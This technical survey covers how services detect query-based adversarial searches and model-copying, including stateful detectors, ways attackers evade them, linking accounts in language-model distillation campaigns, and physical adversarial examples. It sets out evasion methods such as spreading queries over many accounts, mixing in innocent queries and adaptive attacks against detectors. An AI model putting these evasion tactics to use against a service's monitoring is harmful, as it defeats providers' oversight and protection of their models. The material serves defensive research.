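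These logs would contain almost none of the signs of a boundary search. The emails or files used for training needn't resemble one another, and their scores needn't be close to the threshold. An antivirus customer or a product reviewer might also scan a mixture of clean and malicious files. The volume or unusual variety of the queries might attract attention, but an attacker could divide them among many accounts.

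The few queries that test the finished inputs may be more informative. If the attacker altered files they had also scanned to train the surrogate, the service will have records of the originals. Kaspersky's method added new sections to each malicious file and left the existing ones intact, so a responder who recovered an altered file could search earlier scans for the same sections. A match might identify the account that submitted the original, and the responder could then check that account's other queries to see whether it had been collecting training data.

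## Detecting a search in the history of queries

Attackers who search for a decision boundary usually send many related queries, so a service can look for the search by comparing each query with earlier ones. This is query-history detection, which papers call stateful detection because the detector has to store information about past queries. The detector has to find signs of a search, preferably before the search succeeds, but it doesn't have to judge whether any single input is adversarial.

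### Comparing inputs

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first such detector in 2020. It keeps a separate query history for each account. A neural network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. For each new query, the detector finds the k nearest neighbours in the account's history and averages their ℓ2 distances from the query. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack, and the service can close the account.

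Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 1.5. A query from a boundary search might have neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, an average of 0.3, so the detector flags it. A customer who uploads the same photograph twice might have neighbours at 0, 6 and 7.5, an average of 4.5, so the detector does not flag the second upload. Averaging over several neighbours therefore prevents an occasional duplicate from triggering the detector. The main weakness is that each account has a separate history, so an attacker with many accounts can send only a few related queries from each.

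Blacklight, a detector from 2022, compares queries across all accounts. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe how it turns an image into a fingerprint:

1. Sort the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins of width 50. Values of 120 and 124 then count as the same.
2. Slide a window along the image, covering 20 values at a time for small images and 50 for larger photographs.
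3. Compute a hash of each window, which is a code that is identical for identical windows and completely different for all others.
4. Keep the top 50 hashes.

Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares too many hashes with that of any earlier query. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 windows. Moving one value into a different bin changes at most 20 windows, less than 1% of the total. The tiny steps that HopSkipJump takes near the boundary would leave most fingerprints almost unchanged.

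PIHA, from 2023, uses perceptual hashing, which gives similar-looking images similar codes. It blurs the image, keeps only the hue, sums it over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, and records how each block's sum compares with its neighbours'. Noise within a block largely cancels in the sum, so it seldom changes which of two blocks has the higher value. The method doesn't work on greyscale images, which have no hue.

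Detection rates for these methods depend heavily on the attack. In *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Blacklight on ImageNet. It flagged 98% of queries from the NES attack but only 3% from Boundary Attack. A detector that misses most of an attacker's queries can still reveal the attack. Blacklight first flagged Boundary Attack after about nine queries on average. If every query had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, a search of 100 queries would produce at least one flag 95% of the time.

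The share of queries flagged also depends on the length of the test. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged all the Boundary Attack queries in tests by Lee and colleagues, who used only the first 50 queries of each attack, but only 21% in Li's tests, which followed each attack for much longer.

### Comparing changes and links

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) describes a detector that examines the changes between successive queries rather than the images themselves. For three queries in a row, x₁, x₂ and x₃, the changes are δ₁ = x₂ − x₁ and δ₂ = x₃ − x₂. The detector computes the cosine of the angle between δ₁ and δ₂, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

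Attack algorithms produce characteristic values. During a binary search, all queries lie on one line, so the cosine is always 1 or −1. When HopSkipJump samples points around a boundary point x, it sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where each u is a random change of the same length r. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so the product of any two different u's is close to zero. This gives the cosine in three steps:

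1. The changes are δ₁ = u₂ − u₁ and δ₂ = u₃ − u₂.
2. Their product is about −r², because only the term −u₂·u₂ remains. Each has a length of about √2 × r.
3. The cosine is therefore about −r² / 2r² = −0.5.

NES tries each random change together with its opposite, and the same reasoning gives a cosine of −0.71. Unrelated photographs also tend to give negative cosines, but these vary much more than those from an attack. The detector makes a histogram of the last 256 cosines and passes it to a small neural network trained on histograms from known attacks. In tests on six attacks, it detected at least 99.4% of attack queries. It can also identify which algorithm is being used, though less reliably. It identified SimBA every time on ImageNet but only 5.6% of the time on CIFAR-10.

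Query provenance analysis, the method from Li's team, instead links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. The links form separate groups of queries, and each group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links.

Summing the similarities between linked queries can expose a search even when no two queries are very alike. Suppose a detector that compares single pairs flags any similarity above 0.8, and an attacker keeps every similarity down to 0.3. No pair is flagged, but a group of 200 queries joined by 199 links scores 199 × 0.3, or about 60. Two identical uploads from a customer score only 1. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores. A neural network then checks each group's shape, because searches tend to alternate between bursts of queries around one point and steps to a new one. In tests with HopSkipJump, removing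 the shape check raised the false positive rate from 0% to 5.3%.

With attacks making up 1% of the traffic, query provenance analysis flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of innocent ones, averaged over four sets of images. Blacklight flagged 71% of attack queries and 0.77% of innocent ones. Query provenance analysis needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with five for Blacklight, because it waits until a group has more than 15 members.

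### The IBM and Stony Brook simulation

Eykholt and colleagues counted Square Attack's queries in a larger simulation of attackers against simple detectors at IBM Research and Stony Brook University. They attacked two versions of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, meaning its training data included adversarial examples. They ran PGD and Square Attack 100 times on each version, and every attack succeeded when there was no detector.

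They then added one of three detectors, each of which remembered the last 50 queries. The first measured the ℓ∞ distance between queries, the second used a locality-sensitive hash (a code that similar inputs tend to share), and the third was Blacklight. To win, the attacker had to cause an error before the detector raised an alarm. The table gives the number of attacks caught out of 100, with the average number of queries before detection in brackets:

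| Training and attack | Queries to succeed with no detector | ℓ∞ distance | Locality-sensitive hash | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, PGD | 6.7 | 65 (6.0) | 51 (6.5) | 59 (6.2) |
| Adversarial, PGD | 20.8 | 94 (6.0) | 87 (7.9) | 93 (6.2) |
| Ordinary, Square Attack | 63.4 | 66 (21.6) | 83 (17.4) | 76 (17.1) |
| Adversarial, Square Attack | 71.6 | 76 (34.2) | 92 (21.5) | 87 (22.4) |

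Most of the attacks that escaped detection used few queries. For example, the PGD attacks that got past Blacklight on the ordinary model used an average of 3.2 queries. Adversarial training made the detectors more effective because it forced attackers to search for longer.

The Square Attack results are more relevant to a deployed service than the PGD results, because PGD needs the model's gradients, and an attacker who has those can work offline. The detectors checked only the input produced at the end of each round, even though a round could include several queries, so a service that checked every query might catch attacks sooner.

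The team next let the attacker send innocent queries between rounds of the attack. This experiment used Blacklight and the adversarially trained model:

| Innocent rounds between attack rounds | PGD attacks caught | Square Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| 7 | 86 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| 15 | 80 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| 35 | 75 of 100 | 67 of the 90 reported |

With gaps longer than 35 rounds, almost every attack succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues point out that this takes the attacker more time and extra queries, and that an attacker who underestimates the detector's memory risks detection. Even so, 50 queries is a very short memory. If a service receives a million queries a day and compares them across all accounts, its last 50 cover about four seconds, so a practical detector needs to store far more.

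Comparing queries across accounts could also produce false alarms when different customers send similar inputs. The team ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 recordings of voice commands, and found no false matches. The landmark result is encouraging because different people often photograph the same building. But all three collections are standard test sets, and real customers also send retries, bursts of near-identical photographs and video.

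### Innocent inputs that look alike

Park and colleagues measured false positives on several kinds of innocent traffic, with very different results:

| Innocent images | Blacklight | PIHA | Changes between queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated CIFAR-10 images | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated ImageNet photographs | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared images from aircraft | 16.92% | Not applicable | 1.29% |
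| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

The same Blacklight detector had false positive rates from 0% to 25% on different traffic, because it measures similarity between queries and some innocent queries are similar. Examining the changes between queries helped with most kinds of traffic, but much less with successive film frames.

False positive rates also depend on whether researchers count single images or whole sequences. If errors were independent, a rate of 2.17% per image would produce at least one false positive in about two thirds of innocent sequences of 50 images. Lee and colleagues counted whole sequences. They gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 security camera stills, and it flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. Of 100 sequences of unrelated images, it flagged none with the CIFAR-10 settings and 18 with the ImageNet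 settings.

Some services receive similar inputs all the time. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested AdvQDet, a newer detector that compares images using a neural network, on photographs of German road signs. They counted a match between signs of different types as a false positive. At one threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 99.5% of signs showing a speed limit of 80. At a stricter threshold, it wrongly flagged 72.6% of these signs and 0.5% of stop signs, which look less like other signs.

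Results for images may not carry over to other inputs. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that, in most tests on malware classifiers, attackers evaded earlier query-history detectors more than 60% of the time. Its own detector, designed for malware, kept the evasion rate to about 18% at worst.

### Testing the scores for a trend

Lee and colleagues try to separate attacks from harmless near-duplicates by adding a second test. The first stage is deliberately oversensitive and collects similar queries using a method like Blacklight's, but with wider bins and some random rounding. Once the first stage has collected at least 15, the second checks whether the model's scores are correlated over time.

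For each query in the group, the detector takes the score for the class that the model assigned to the first one. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation between successive values:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of scores, ρₖ is the correlation between each score and the one k places earlier, and the sum runs over the chosen values of k. A large Q means the scores are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there are 15 scores and the test uses only k = 1. A correlation of 0.7 gives Q = 15 × 17 × 0.49 / 14, or about 8.9. Independent scores would produce a value that high only about 0.3% of the time, which is below the researchers' threshold of 2.5%, so the detector reports an attack. A correlation of 0.2 gives a Q of about 0.7, which independent scores often produce.

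The researchers mixed the first 50 queries of various attacks with 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills. On ImageNet, they report an average true positive rate of 1.00 for the new detector and an average false positive rate of at most 0.06, compared with 0.42 for Blacklight. The new detector's false positive rate reached 0.09 for one of the five attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average false positive rate was 0.00 for the new detector and 0.31 for Blacklight. A version of Blacklight tuned for accuracy had no false positives on either set of images, but it detected only 54% of attack queries on ImageNet and 67% on CIFAR-10.

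In this experiment, the "false positive rate" is the share of flagged queries that were innocent. The term usually means the share of innocent queries that the detector flagged, which can be very different. Suppose a stream contains 1,000 attack queries and 7,000 innocent ones, and a detector flags 910 of the attack queries. If 42% of all its flags are wrong, it has also flagged about 660 innocent queries, which is a false positive rate of about 9% in the usual sense.

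In the test on whole sequences, which used the usual definition, the new detector flagged all 100 attacks and none of 300 innocent sequences, including the camera stills and repeated copies of an image with random noise. A busy service should still expect some false alarms, since a threshold of 2.5% allows about one in 40 groups of similar but independent queries to fail by chance. Honest users who revise an input until a filter accepts it may also produce a real trend, which the Ljung–Box test can't distinguish from an attacker's.

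### Attackers who know about the detector

The first query-history detectors worked well against attackers who ignored them. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers who adapted to the detectors could raise their success rate from near zero to nearly 100%. In Li's later tests, adaptive attacks of this type succeeded on average 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. These detectors rejected suspicious queries immediately, so an attacker could use the rejections to search for the detector's boundary as well as the model's. A service that records suspicious queries without reacting at once reveals less to the attacker, but it also lets the search continue.

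Newer detectors seemed to resist the same type of attack, which succeeded only 4% of the time against query provenance analysis and between 0% and 5% of the time against Park's detector. Lee and colleagues tested their similarity stage on 20 images from each of two collections, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the adaptive attacks in the same experiment also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, whereas the corresponding attacks in Li's tests succeeded 82% and 98% of the time. The attacks in Lee's experiment may have been less effective.

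Ali and colleagues then re-examined three detectors whose designers had reported little or no success for adaptive attackers. Park's detector failed against a standard Square Attack with a limit on the ℓ∞ size of the change, which the detector's designers hadn't tested. The attack succeeded 63.8% of the time with changes of up to 0.01 and 99.8% with changes of up to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against query provenance analysis, a standard Square Attack limited to 0.05 succeeded 32.5% of the time, and versions with repeated attempts and larger changes reached 96%.

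AdvQDet was the most resistant detector. A new attack designed to make related queries look dissimilar succeeded against it 21% of the time at first, and 75.5% of the time after 21 restarts and an increase in the permitted change from 0.05 to 0.09. Ali and colleagues then added random cropping, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict what the detector and the model will receive. This reduced the success rate to 49.0%. Cropping also helped at the 0.05 limit, but an attacker who used many more queries regained some of the lost success.

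These figures measure how often an attacker obtained an adversarial example, not how often an investigator would notice the attempt. In the test where a standard Square Attack succeeded against query provenance analysis 32.5% of the time, the detector flagged 98% of the queries. In the new attack's first run, it flagged only 2.6%, but that is still about 18 of 700 queries. If the detector has a false positive rate of 0.04%, 700 innocent queries would produce fewer than one flag on average. A responder who could tell that the queries belonged together would have strong evidence of a search.

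Testing a detector against known attacks gives only an upper limit on how well it will perform. *Adversarial Markov Games* (2023) argues that evaluations should include attackers who adjust their settings in response to the defence, and shows that attackers can learn to do this through reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error).

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A more sensitive detector catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Hooda and colleagues proved a formal version of this trade-off for detectors that compare queries. Their detector reduces each input x to features H(x) and flags two inputs if their features are within a distance τ of each other. The proof assumes that the features roughly preserve distances, so that two inputs a distance s apart have features between K_L × s and K_U × s apart.

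Let D be the detection rate, F the probability that two innocent inputs match, M the average distance between innocent inputs, and δ the random change that an attacker adds to an input. The argument has four steps:

1. The detector can catch an attack query only if the size of δ is at most τ / K_L.
2. Two innocent inputs always match if they are within τ / K_U of each other.
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that two innocent inputs are further apart than τ / K_U is at most M × K_U / τ. F is therefore at least 1 − M × K_U / τ, which means that τ can be at most K_U × M / (1 − F).
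4. Putting this limit on τ into the first step gives the result:

D ≤ P(size of δ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − F))

A lower F or a larger spread of attack queries reduces the right-hand side. The theorem therefore gives an upper limit on detection for any permitted false positive rate.

In practice, the ceiling is often too high to limit detection. If innocent CIFAR-10 images are 20 apart on average in ℓ2 distance, the features preserve distance exactly and F is 0.1%, the right-hand side is the probability that the attacker's change is smaller than about 20. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value has a size of about 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.55, so the theorem allows a detection rate of 100%. The theorem would begin to limit detection only at a standard deviation of about 0.36, and that much noise would badly obscure the picture.

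In experiments using a million images from each of two collections, Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA. Detecting more attacks always meant more false positives, and the trade-off got worse as the attack queries spread out. Spreading out the queries therefore makes an attacker harder to detect, but it also makes the attack less efficient, because the queries give a poorer estimate of which direction to move in.

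F is the probability that one pair of inputs matches, but a detector compares each new query with many earlier ones. If F is one in a million and the matches are independent, a query has a 0.01% chance of a false match when compared with 100 earlier queries and a 63% chance when compared with a million. A detector that compares queries across all accounts therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one that keeps a separate history for each account.

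### What a clean log shows

If a detector that works well on the service's own traffic finds nothing, an attacker probably didn't run an ordinary automated search through that service. This result makes an attack of any kind only somewhat less likely, because many attacks don't require such a search. The attacker may have used a surrogate model, obtained the classifier's parameters or relied on expertise, as the teams in the phishing contest did.

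Suppose the detector catches 95% of boundary searches and flags nothing in 99% of logs when there has been no attack. A clean log, meaning one with nothing flagged, then divides the odds of a search by about 20 (99 / 5). But if half of all attackers prepare their inputs without a search, 52.5% of attacks leave a clean log (half of 5%, plus 50%), so a clean log divides the odds of an attack by only about 1.9 (99 / 52.5). If the attackers who do search adapt to the detector, a clean log is even weaker evidence that there was no attack.

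A clean log also covers only the period that the detector remembers. Query provenance analysis clears its memory every 24 hours. Li and colleagues calculate that an attacker who stopped at the first rejection and resumed after each reset could make about 20 queries a day, and would need 333 days to complete a typical attack of 6,721 queries. Ali and colleagues reply that an attacker can start a new search instead of continuing the same one. Each new search might succeed quickly, and in their tests the overall chance of success rose with the number of restarts.

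A responder who already has a suspicious input can search the stored records again without the live detector's limits on memory and time. Comparing that input with 30 million stored queries takes 30 million comparisons, while comparing all the stored queries with one another would take about 450 trillion. If one pair in a million matched falsely, the search would return about 30 false matches, few enough for a person to check. The responder can therefore use a looser threshold than the live detector and may find related queries that it missed.

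A service can detect a search in its past queries only if it has kept something to compare. A Blacklight fingerprint of 50 hashes, at 32 bytes each, takes up 1.6 kilobytes. A million queries a day would therefore produce 1.6 gigabytes of fingerprints a day, compared with about 200 gigabytes of raw images. A service that deletes its raw images after a few days could keep a year of fingerprints in less than 600 gigabytes, but a responder could then search only for the kind of similarity that the fingerprints record.

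## Linking queries from many accounts to one campaign

An attacker can stay under a service's per-account limits by spreading queries across many accounts. If 500 accounts split 10,000 related queries evenly, each sends 20, and a service that investigates accounts with more than 1,000 queries a day will notice none of them. A detector that compares inputs across all accounts may still catch a boundary search, because the inputs resemble one another. Queries sent to copy a model often lack that resemblance, so the responder has to work out which accounts belong to the same campaign.

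### Content and circumstances

Defenders can link accounts that send similar inputs, or inputs that make sense only as parts of one plan. They can also link accounts that share a payment card, network address or timing pattern, or that have similar metadata (the technical details that accompany a request).

Both kinds of link can group innocent accounts together. Hundreds of students may submit the same homework problem, and everyone in an office may share a network address. Both can also miss accounts that belong to a campaign, since an attacker can mix in unrelated inputs or buy separate payment cards and network addresses.

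As with pairs of queries, comparing many pairs of accounts can produce many false links even when coincidences are rare. A service with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs, of which a 500-account campaign makes up about 125,000. If one innocent pair in a million shares a sign used to link accounts, the service will find about 5,000 false links. A responder who follows links from account to account could then attach whole groups of innocent customers to the campaign.

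Starting from an account known to belong to the campaign is safer. The odds that any other account belongs are then about 1 to 200. Suppose 30% of pairs within the campaign share a payment card, but only one in 100,000 other pairs does. A shared card then has a likelihood ratio of 30,000, which raises the odds to 150 to 1, a probability of over 99%. Suppose instead that the two accounts share only a proxy service (a relay that hides the sender's address), as do 60% of campaign pairs and 2% of others. The likelihood ratio is then 30, which raises the odds to only 0.15 to 1, a probability of about 13%.

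### PRADA's test for copying

Much of the early research looked for copying within a single account. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a test based on the distances between an account's queries. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the researchers expected natural inputs to behave similarly. An attacker with few natural images has to make synthetic ones, often by moving earlier images a fixed distance, so the same distances keep recurring. The test has four steps:

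1. For each new query, find the distance to the nearest stored query that the model put in the same class.
2. Add this distance to the account's list. Store the query itself only if the distance is large enough, which saves memory.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, discard any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean.
4. Calculate how well the rest fit a normal distribution, and raise an alarm if the fit is below a threshold.

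The measure of fit is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a normal sample. A perfect fit gives a W of 1. The distances 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 give about 0.99, while 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 give about 0.55.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 produced no false alarms. It detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after they switched from natural to synthetic images at query 100. A third attack, whose first 5,000 queries were random points, went undetected until query 5,560.

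Choosing a threshold was harder for road signs. A threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one attack completely. Raising it to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries but caused many false alarms on series of photographs taken while approaching a sign. Each service therefore needs its own threshold, and some services may have no threshold that works well.

Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could hide from the test by adding dummy queries to make the distances look normal, but would need at least 3 to 10 times as many dummies as useful queries. Using many accounts is easier, because an account that sends 20 queries never reaches the 100 distances that the test requires. The test also relies on the attacker having few natural inputs, but someone copying a spam filter can send it real emails.

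### From single accounts to groups

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) estimated how much of a model several users could reconstruct by pooling the answers they received. When each user had sent 1,000 queries, the estimate was 28% for one user, 51% for three and 69% for five. It is difficult to know whose queries to pool because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of users. Ten users can form 252 different groups of five, while 500 users can form about 255 billion.

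*FDINet* (2023) compares pairs of accounts instead. It measures how far each query's internal features differ from those of the training data, then uses a statistical test to check whether two accounts have similar measurements. Accounts running the same copying algorithm tend to have similar measurements, but two innocent customers who send the same kind of unusual input might too.

Pooling queries also creates a privacy problem, as *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out. If a service rejects a query because it resembles another customer's, the sender learns that someone else submitted something similar. A service can reduce this leak by recording the match without visibly reacting to it.

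*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests how well query content alone can reveal campaigns against language models. Khilar added simulated campaigns to a public log of real chatbot conversations. Fifty attacking accounts sent about 33 queries each per week, as many as a typical user. Methods that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns. The most robust method that examined accounts as a group looked for those whose topics differed from the usual ones in the same direction. In weeks reserved for a final test, it caught every simple campaign and 50–96% of those in which half the queries were copied from real users, with false alarms in at most about 2% of weeks.

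These results depend on attackers making up 14–50% of the accounts examined. At 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable, and 500 attackers among 100,000 accounts make up 0.5%. Content was far more useful when some of the attackers were already known. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method recovered 96–100% of all the campaign's accounts, although this test assumed that the campaign's size was known and used a threshold fitted to the test data.

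Timing can extend a known group in the same way. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, considers a campaign whose software runs a few workers that take turns using many accounts. A worker usually waits for one answer before sending the next query, so the number of accounts in use stays unusually steady. The occupancy ratio measures this:

R = variance of the total number of queries in progress / sum of the variances for each account

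Suppose eight workers are always busy and share 40 accounts equally, each using one account at a time. Each account is then busy 20% of the time and has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the 40 variances add up to 6.4. If the accounts were independent, the number of busy accounts would also have a variance of 6.4, and R would be 1. Here that number is always eight, so its variance is zero and R is 0.

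For several kinds of software, timing methods started from 20% of a group's accounts and ranked the rest within 20 minutes. A randomly chosen member had a 92–100% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen outsider. At 92%, with 3,000 outsiders, an average member would still rank below about 240 of them. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern, so timing can show that accounts share machinery but not what the machinery is for. An attacker can avoid the pattern by giving each worker its own permanent account, though this may slow the campaign if each account has a tight quota.

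### The Anthropic and Google disclosures

The best-documented campaigns against real services aimed to distil language models, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own models, so distillation is an attack only when the model's owner hasn't permitted it.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 each. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese companies:

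| Company | Exchanges | Published signs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Shared payments and timing link accounts to one another, but linking them to a company takes other evidence, such as the metadata. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. That fits a centrally run campaign, but ordinary customers also switch to new models.

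Anthropic did not publish the metadata or say how often innocent accounts showed the same signs, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the evidence is. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported sceptical reactions online and said no lawsuits had been announced, but included no reply from the three companies.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning instead of a summary. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the sender wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. It did not name the sender, give the number of accounts or explain how it had connected the prompts.

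The later cases were larger and more varied. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to operators linked to Alibaba. They used more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. Khilar notes that Anthropic linked these accounts through a fixed prompt they all used. In another campaign, 5,380 accounts relayed almost 300,000 requests from real customers in ten days. That is fewer than six per account per day, so a volume limit that could catch the first campaign could not catch this one.

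The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including the three from February, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). This supports Anthropic's attribution, but the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own data. They advised providers to compare activity with one another, because the campaigns were spread over several services. One sign they listed, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), is round-the-clock use without idle periods, which is also normal for a company's automated systems.

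In October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had reduced by 90–99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). It had banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported a false positive rate below 0.1%. The reduction covers only extraction that Anthropic could measure, and some distillers may have moved to accounts it had not linked.

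### What carries over to classifiers

Payment, network and account records can help link queries in the same way whatever the model produces. Signs based on query volume carry over less well to small classifiers, because copying one takes far fewer queries. One attack in Juuti's tests on handwritten digits used 1,600 queries, or about three per account if spread across 500 accounts.

Timing is also weaker evidence when answers are fast. In the example with eight workers and 40 accounts, suppose each answer takes 20 milliseconds and the worker then waits 100 milliseconds before its next query. Each worker is busy only a sixth of the time, and R rises from 0 to about 0.86, much closer to the value for independent accounts.

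Some defences for language models can't be applied to classifiers that always give the same label to the same input. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) avoids the need to link accounts by coordinating the random choices in a model's answers to similar queries from different accounts. Each customer sees normal answers, but an attacker who pools answers from many accounts learns less. These classifiers make no random choices, so the method has nothing to coordinate.

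### Copying or evasion?

Once the responder has linked a group of accounts, their combined queries can suggest what the sender was trying to do. Suppose the group sent 10,000 queries to a road-sign classifier. If the queries are variants of five photographs, and the classifier's answers alternate between two classes, the sender was probably searching for adversarial examples. If the queries cover dozens of sign types with few near-duplicates, the sender was more likely trying to copy the classifier.

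Closeness to the boundary alone doesn't show whether queries are meant to copy the model or to find an adversarial example. In one of the copying attacks that Juuti and colleagues tested, 75% of the queries were points near the surrogate's decision boundary, because those points are informative. But a copier needs points along much of the boundary, while an attacker seeking one adversarial example can concentrate on a small part of it. The responder should therefore count how many different inputs and pairs of classes the queries involve.

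Copying can also involve a narrow range of queries. Google treated breadth as a sign of copying, but Anthropic's signs included huge volumes of similar prompts aimed at a few capabilities. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) distinguishes copying a model's knowledge, which requires systematic coverage of a subject, from copying how it carries out complex tasks, which may involve very little variety. Someone copying a malware classifier might care about only one file type. Evidence of copying also doesn't rule out a later attack, because the copier may be preparing an evasion, as in the Proofpoint case.

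Resellers make linking difficult because their accounts share an operator but serve different customers. Anthropic found one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Payment and timing could link all of these accounts, but treating them as one campaign would implicate customers who had no part in it. Their combined queries would also look broad simply because many people sent them. The responder needs to separate the customers by the content of their queries. This should work for an ordinary boundary search, whose near-identical inputs stand out even if the reseller spreads them across many accounts.

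Linking queries to a campaign may not work if the copier is the reseller and collects the answers to its customers' genuine requests. Khilar proved a limit here. If innocent groups with the same pattern of queries appear in a share π of weeks, a monitor allowed false alarms in a share α of innocent weeks can detect at most α/π of the campaigns. If π is 10% and α is 1%, it can detect at most 10% of them. Establishing what happened to the answers would then require evidence from outside the queries, such as a contract or the reseller's records.

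Academic evaluation can look just like copying. When Khilar simulated researchers running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, one detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Copiers also use public data sets, so recognising the test set isn't enough to identify a researcher. A researcher can usually name the project and explain why it needed several accounts, and the queries should stop when the evaluation ends.

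With security testing, the question is again whether the sender had permission. If a test uses many accounts, the tester should give the service a list of them in advance. Otherwise, a responder who knows that a test is under way may dismiss a real attacker's accounts as part of it.

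## What makes an adversarial example physical

An attacker who sticks a pattern on a road sign doesn't need an account or have to upload a file. A passing car's camera takes the picture that its classifier misreads, so the responder has no sender to trace and often no query history to search. The evidence may be the altered sign or just a witness's memory of it.

A physical adversarial example meets three conditions:

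1. It acts through the system's own sensor, usually a camera.
2. Someone made or placed it to cause the error.
3. The error depends on its design, and not merely on the fact that it covers the object or blinds the sensor.

A bin bag over a stop sign meets the first two conditions but not the third, because any opaque bag would do. Comparing a design with a plain covering shows whether the design itself matters. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed a clothing pattern that hides the wearer from pedestrian detectors. In simulated tests on the YOLO-v2 detector, the pattern made 90% of detections fail, while plain white, plain grey and random patterns made only 13% to 17% fail.

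Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) made a similar check in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*. They projected patterns onto road signs in near-infrared light, which many cameras record but people can't see. A plain spot of the same light didn't change the classifier's answer, so the patterns caused the errors.

### Early demonstrations

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues designed glasses frames that made face-recognition software misidentify the wearer. They favoured colours that a printer could reproduce accurately. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier label it as a different sign.

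Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a production Tesla Model S running 2018 software. The team made small changes to the road surface that misled the car into the lane for oncoming traffic. They also interfered with its automatic wipers, which used a camera and a neural network to estimate how likely the windscreen was to be wet. The researchers had studied the car's internal software, but neither attack required hacking the car first.

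In the same project, the team also broke into the driver-assistance computer and took remote control of the steering. This was not an adversarial example, because no classifier had to make a mistake. A responder who knows only that a car swerved has to consider both an intrusion and an adversarial example.

### Designing for many views at once

A digital attack has to work on only one list of pixel values. A sticker has to work on many different pictures as a car approaches, and its designer controls neither the light nor the angle. The usual solution is a method called expectation over transformation, which looks for the change δ that minimises

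E[L(t(x + δ))]

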